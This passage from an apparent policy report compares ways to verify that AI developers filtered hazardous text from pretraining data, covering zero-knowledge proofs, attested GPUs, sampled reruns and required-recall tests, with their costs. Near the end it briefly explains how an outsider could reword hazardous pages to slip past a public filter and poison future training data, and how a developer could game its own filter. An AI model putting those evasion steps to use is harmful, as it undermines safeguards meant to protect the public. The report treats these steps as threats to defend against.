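If proving times kept falling as fast as they did between 2024 and 2026, the compute needed for a full neural proof of a 405-billion-parameter model would drop to 1% of training compute in less than two years. This may be optimistic, since part of the improvement came from switching to smaller numbers, which developers can't do again.

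Better provers can't bring the overhead down to 1% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, because running the classifier without a proof already exceeds that. More efficient proving would therefore help frontier developers most, while small developers would still have a reason to prefer a simple filter.

### Attested hardware

A developer can also use hardware with built-in security features to show that it ran a filter. This approach, which chipmakers call confidential computing, runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Filtering a corpus this way would take four steps.

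1. The auditor reviews the code of a program that filters documents and builds a Merkle tree from those that remain.
2. The developer starts the program in the protected area, and the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The program reads the corpus, applies the filter, and signs the Merkle root of the retained documents.
4. The auditor checks the signatures and never sees the text.

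Confidential-computing hardware doesn't have to prove each multiplication, so the overhead is a small fraction of the filter's normal running cost. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with protection on and off, using one machine with eight B200s, which are recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Overhead |
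|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four or eight GPUs, well configured | About 1.5 to 3% |
| Inference with standard software settings | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their explanation of the overhead is specific enough for others to test. Arithmetic on the GPU runs at full speed, but each command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test with 181 commands per step, protection made the program 2.41 times slower. Bundling the commands reduced this to 1.04 times.

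A neural filter's overhead should be near the low end of this range. ModernBERT-Large fits on one GPU, so it needs no encrypted traffic between GPUs, and it can process documents in large batches. Encrypted transfers to the GPU run at about 10 gigabytes per second, fast enough to move the whole *Deep Ignorance* corpus in four minutes.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger slowdowns on an older GPU. Requests took about 21% longer with Mistral-7B and 27 to 30% longer with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even a 30% overhead is tiny compared with that of a proof.

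The drawback is that the auditor has to trust the hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured only its speed and assumed it was secure. Song points out that the auditor relies on the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions. This risk may be acceptable to a national regulator dealing with a domestic company, and the UK AI Security Institute has already used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Rival states would find it much harder to accept, since either might suspect the other of tampering with the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

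### Re-running the filter on a sample

An auditor can instead rerun the filter on documents drawn at random from the committed corpus, but this is hard to do without seeing the text. In Cankaya's design, the developer loads the selected documents into an isolated machine in a guarded room, and the machine releases only a result in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. Several machines from different supply chains repeat the computation, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya treats this as plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, to be adopted if they mature.

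The table compares the methods for the *Deep Ignorance* corpus. The sample is large enough to rule out 500 flagged documents with 99% confidence, and the row for attested hardware uses an assumed overhead of 1% to 40%.

| Method | Keyword list | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Run the filter without any check | 2.2 processor-core hours | 590 GPU-hours |
| Attested hardware, every document | 2.2 to 3.1 processor-core hours | 600 to 830 GPU-hours |
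| Auditor re-runs 4.6 million documents | About a minute on one core | 5 GPU-hours |
| Zero-knowledge proof, every document | 16 to 33 GPU-hours | 145,000 to 226,000 GPU-hours |

Checking a neural filter with attested hardware or a re-run adds at most a few hundred GPU-hours to the compute needed to run it. Most of the money goes on the secure room, the inspections and the staff, which cost the same for any filter. Where both sides accept such a check, developers have little reason to choose a weaker filter to save on verification. The incentive remains where the two sides trust neither the chips nor the room, which is also when zero-knowledge proofs are most useful.

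None of these checks shows that the developer trained the model on the filtered corpus, but this gap is also much the same for every filter. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the idea of proving which data produced a model, and suggested using it to detect training on harmful sources. Their method relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. This helps confirm that the developer used the declared data, but Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that it is poor at detecting undeclared additions, such as a hidden set of virology papers.

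Liu and Sharma's own system records fingerprints of the model and the data at every training step, then replays randomly chosen steps to check them. It made training a 2-billion-parameter model at most 1.19 times slower. The verifier needs access to the model and the training data to confirm that a particular document was left out, so a developer with secret data would still need a secure room or something similar.

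### A required minimum recall

The most direct remedy is for the rule to set a minimum recall. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a filter is effective as well as whether the developer implemented it correctly.

1. The auditor assembles a labelled test set and publishes a commitment to it, which prevents later changes.
2. The developer commits to the filter, including its threshold and the steps that prepare the text.
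3. The auditor reveals the test documents.
4. The developer proves the filter's decision on each one, and the auditor calculates the recall.
5. The developer uses the same commitment when it proves that the filter would keep every document in the retained corpus.

The order stops the developer from adding the exact words of the test documents to its keyword list. The last step stops it from passing the test with one filter and cleaning the corpus with another. The closest precedent that Xia and colleagues describe is a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses.

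For 30,000 documents of average length and a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large, the proof covers

$$30{,}000 \times 1{,}100 \times 3.95 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16} \text{ parameter-tokens}.$$

At 2.4 to 3.75 picoseconds each, this takes 8.7 to 13.6 GPU-hours, or about $22 to $34. That is less than 0.1% of the training compute for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The same test takes a few GPU-seconds for a keyword list. Labelling would be the main expense, since 30,000 labels take 1,500 hours if an expert needs three minutes per document.

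What the test can measure depends on how the auditor chooses its documents. If the auditor draws all 30,000 at random from an unfiltered corpus in which 1% are hazardous, only about 300 of them measure recall. To show a recall of at least 95% with 99% confidence, the filter could miss no more than six. A test with 10,000 hazardous documents would measure recall to within about 0.4 percentage points, but the auditor would have to find those documents. If the auditor searched for them with a keyword list, the test would not measure recall on hazardous text that contains no listed terms. The test set should therefore include a random sample, even if most of the hazardous documents come from elsewhere.

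A filter can also have a high average score despite a serious gap. If 5% of the hazardous test documents are in Chinese, a filter that misses all of them can still score 95%. Separate minimums for each language and subject would prevent this but require more labelling.

In the keyword-list example, a minimum recall of 95% would change the developer's choice, because the two-match rule passes with 98% and the three-match rule fails with 92%. The developer would still look for the cheapest filter that passes, but that is harmless if the test is good. If simple filters have poor recall on ordinary web pages, the developer would have to combine several of them or pay for a neural filter.

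The developer also has to see the test documents to make the proof, so each test set works only once, and the auditor would have to give the developer a selected collection of dangerous texts. Running the test in a secure room or on attested hardware avoids both problems, because neither side has to see the other's material.

The choice of proof system matters too, because Solberg's Sable leaks a secret model's weights after roughly 20,000 proofs. The test would exceed that number with one proof per document. Packing about 15 documents into each proof would cut the number of proofs to roughly 2,000, but a small classifier might leak sooner than the large models for which Solberg made the estimate.

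### Public and secret filters

If the filter is public, the auditor can measure its recall without any proof. Running ModernBERT-Large on 30,000 documents takes about two GPU-minutes. Outside researchers can also look for missing terms, odd exceptions and languages that the filter doesn't cover.

Publishing the filter makes it easier to evade. Someone who wants future models to learn a hazardous method could reword a web page describing it until the filter passes the page, then wait for developers to collect it.

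A detailed keyword list may also point readers to hazards. The *Deep Ignorance* list includes many ordinary laboratory terms, but a list built by weapons experts could serve as a guide to what to read. A public linear classifier might be worse, because anyone could sort its weights and see which words experts considered most telling. Publishing only hashes of the terms would give little protection, since an outsider could hash every term in a biology dictionary and look for matches.

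A rule based on a broad category, such as a family of organisms, reveals much less to an outsider than a list of laboratory techniques does. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filters that exclude proteins according to the organisms they come from. The researchers published these rules but withheld the filtered data, the excluded data and the trained models, partly because they found that further training could undo the filtering at fairly low cost.

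A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring every developer to prove that it applied a public filter made of broad, well-known terms, and letting each developer add a secret filter whose recall it proves separately.

A developer can game its own filter even if the filter is kept secret from the public, because the developer has to run it. A dishonest developer could test hazardous documents against the filter, reword the ones it wanted to keep, and still produce a valid proof. To catch this, the auditor needs a different filter that the developer has never seen. The auditor could run it in a secure room on a random sample of the retained documents and have a cleared expert read whatever it flags. A classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large would need about five GPU-hours to check 4.6 million documents. This check might also find hazardous text that an honest developer's filter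 had missed.
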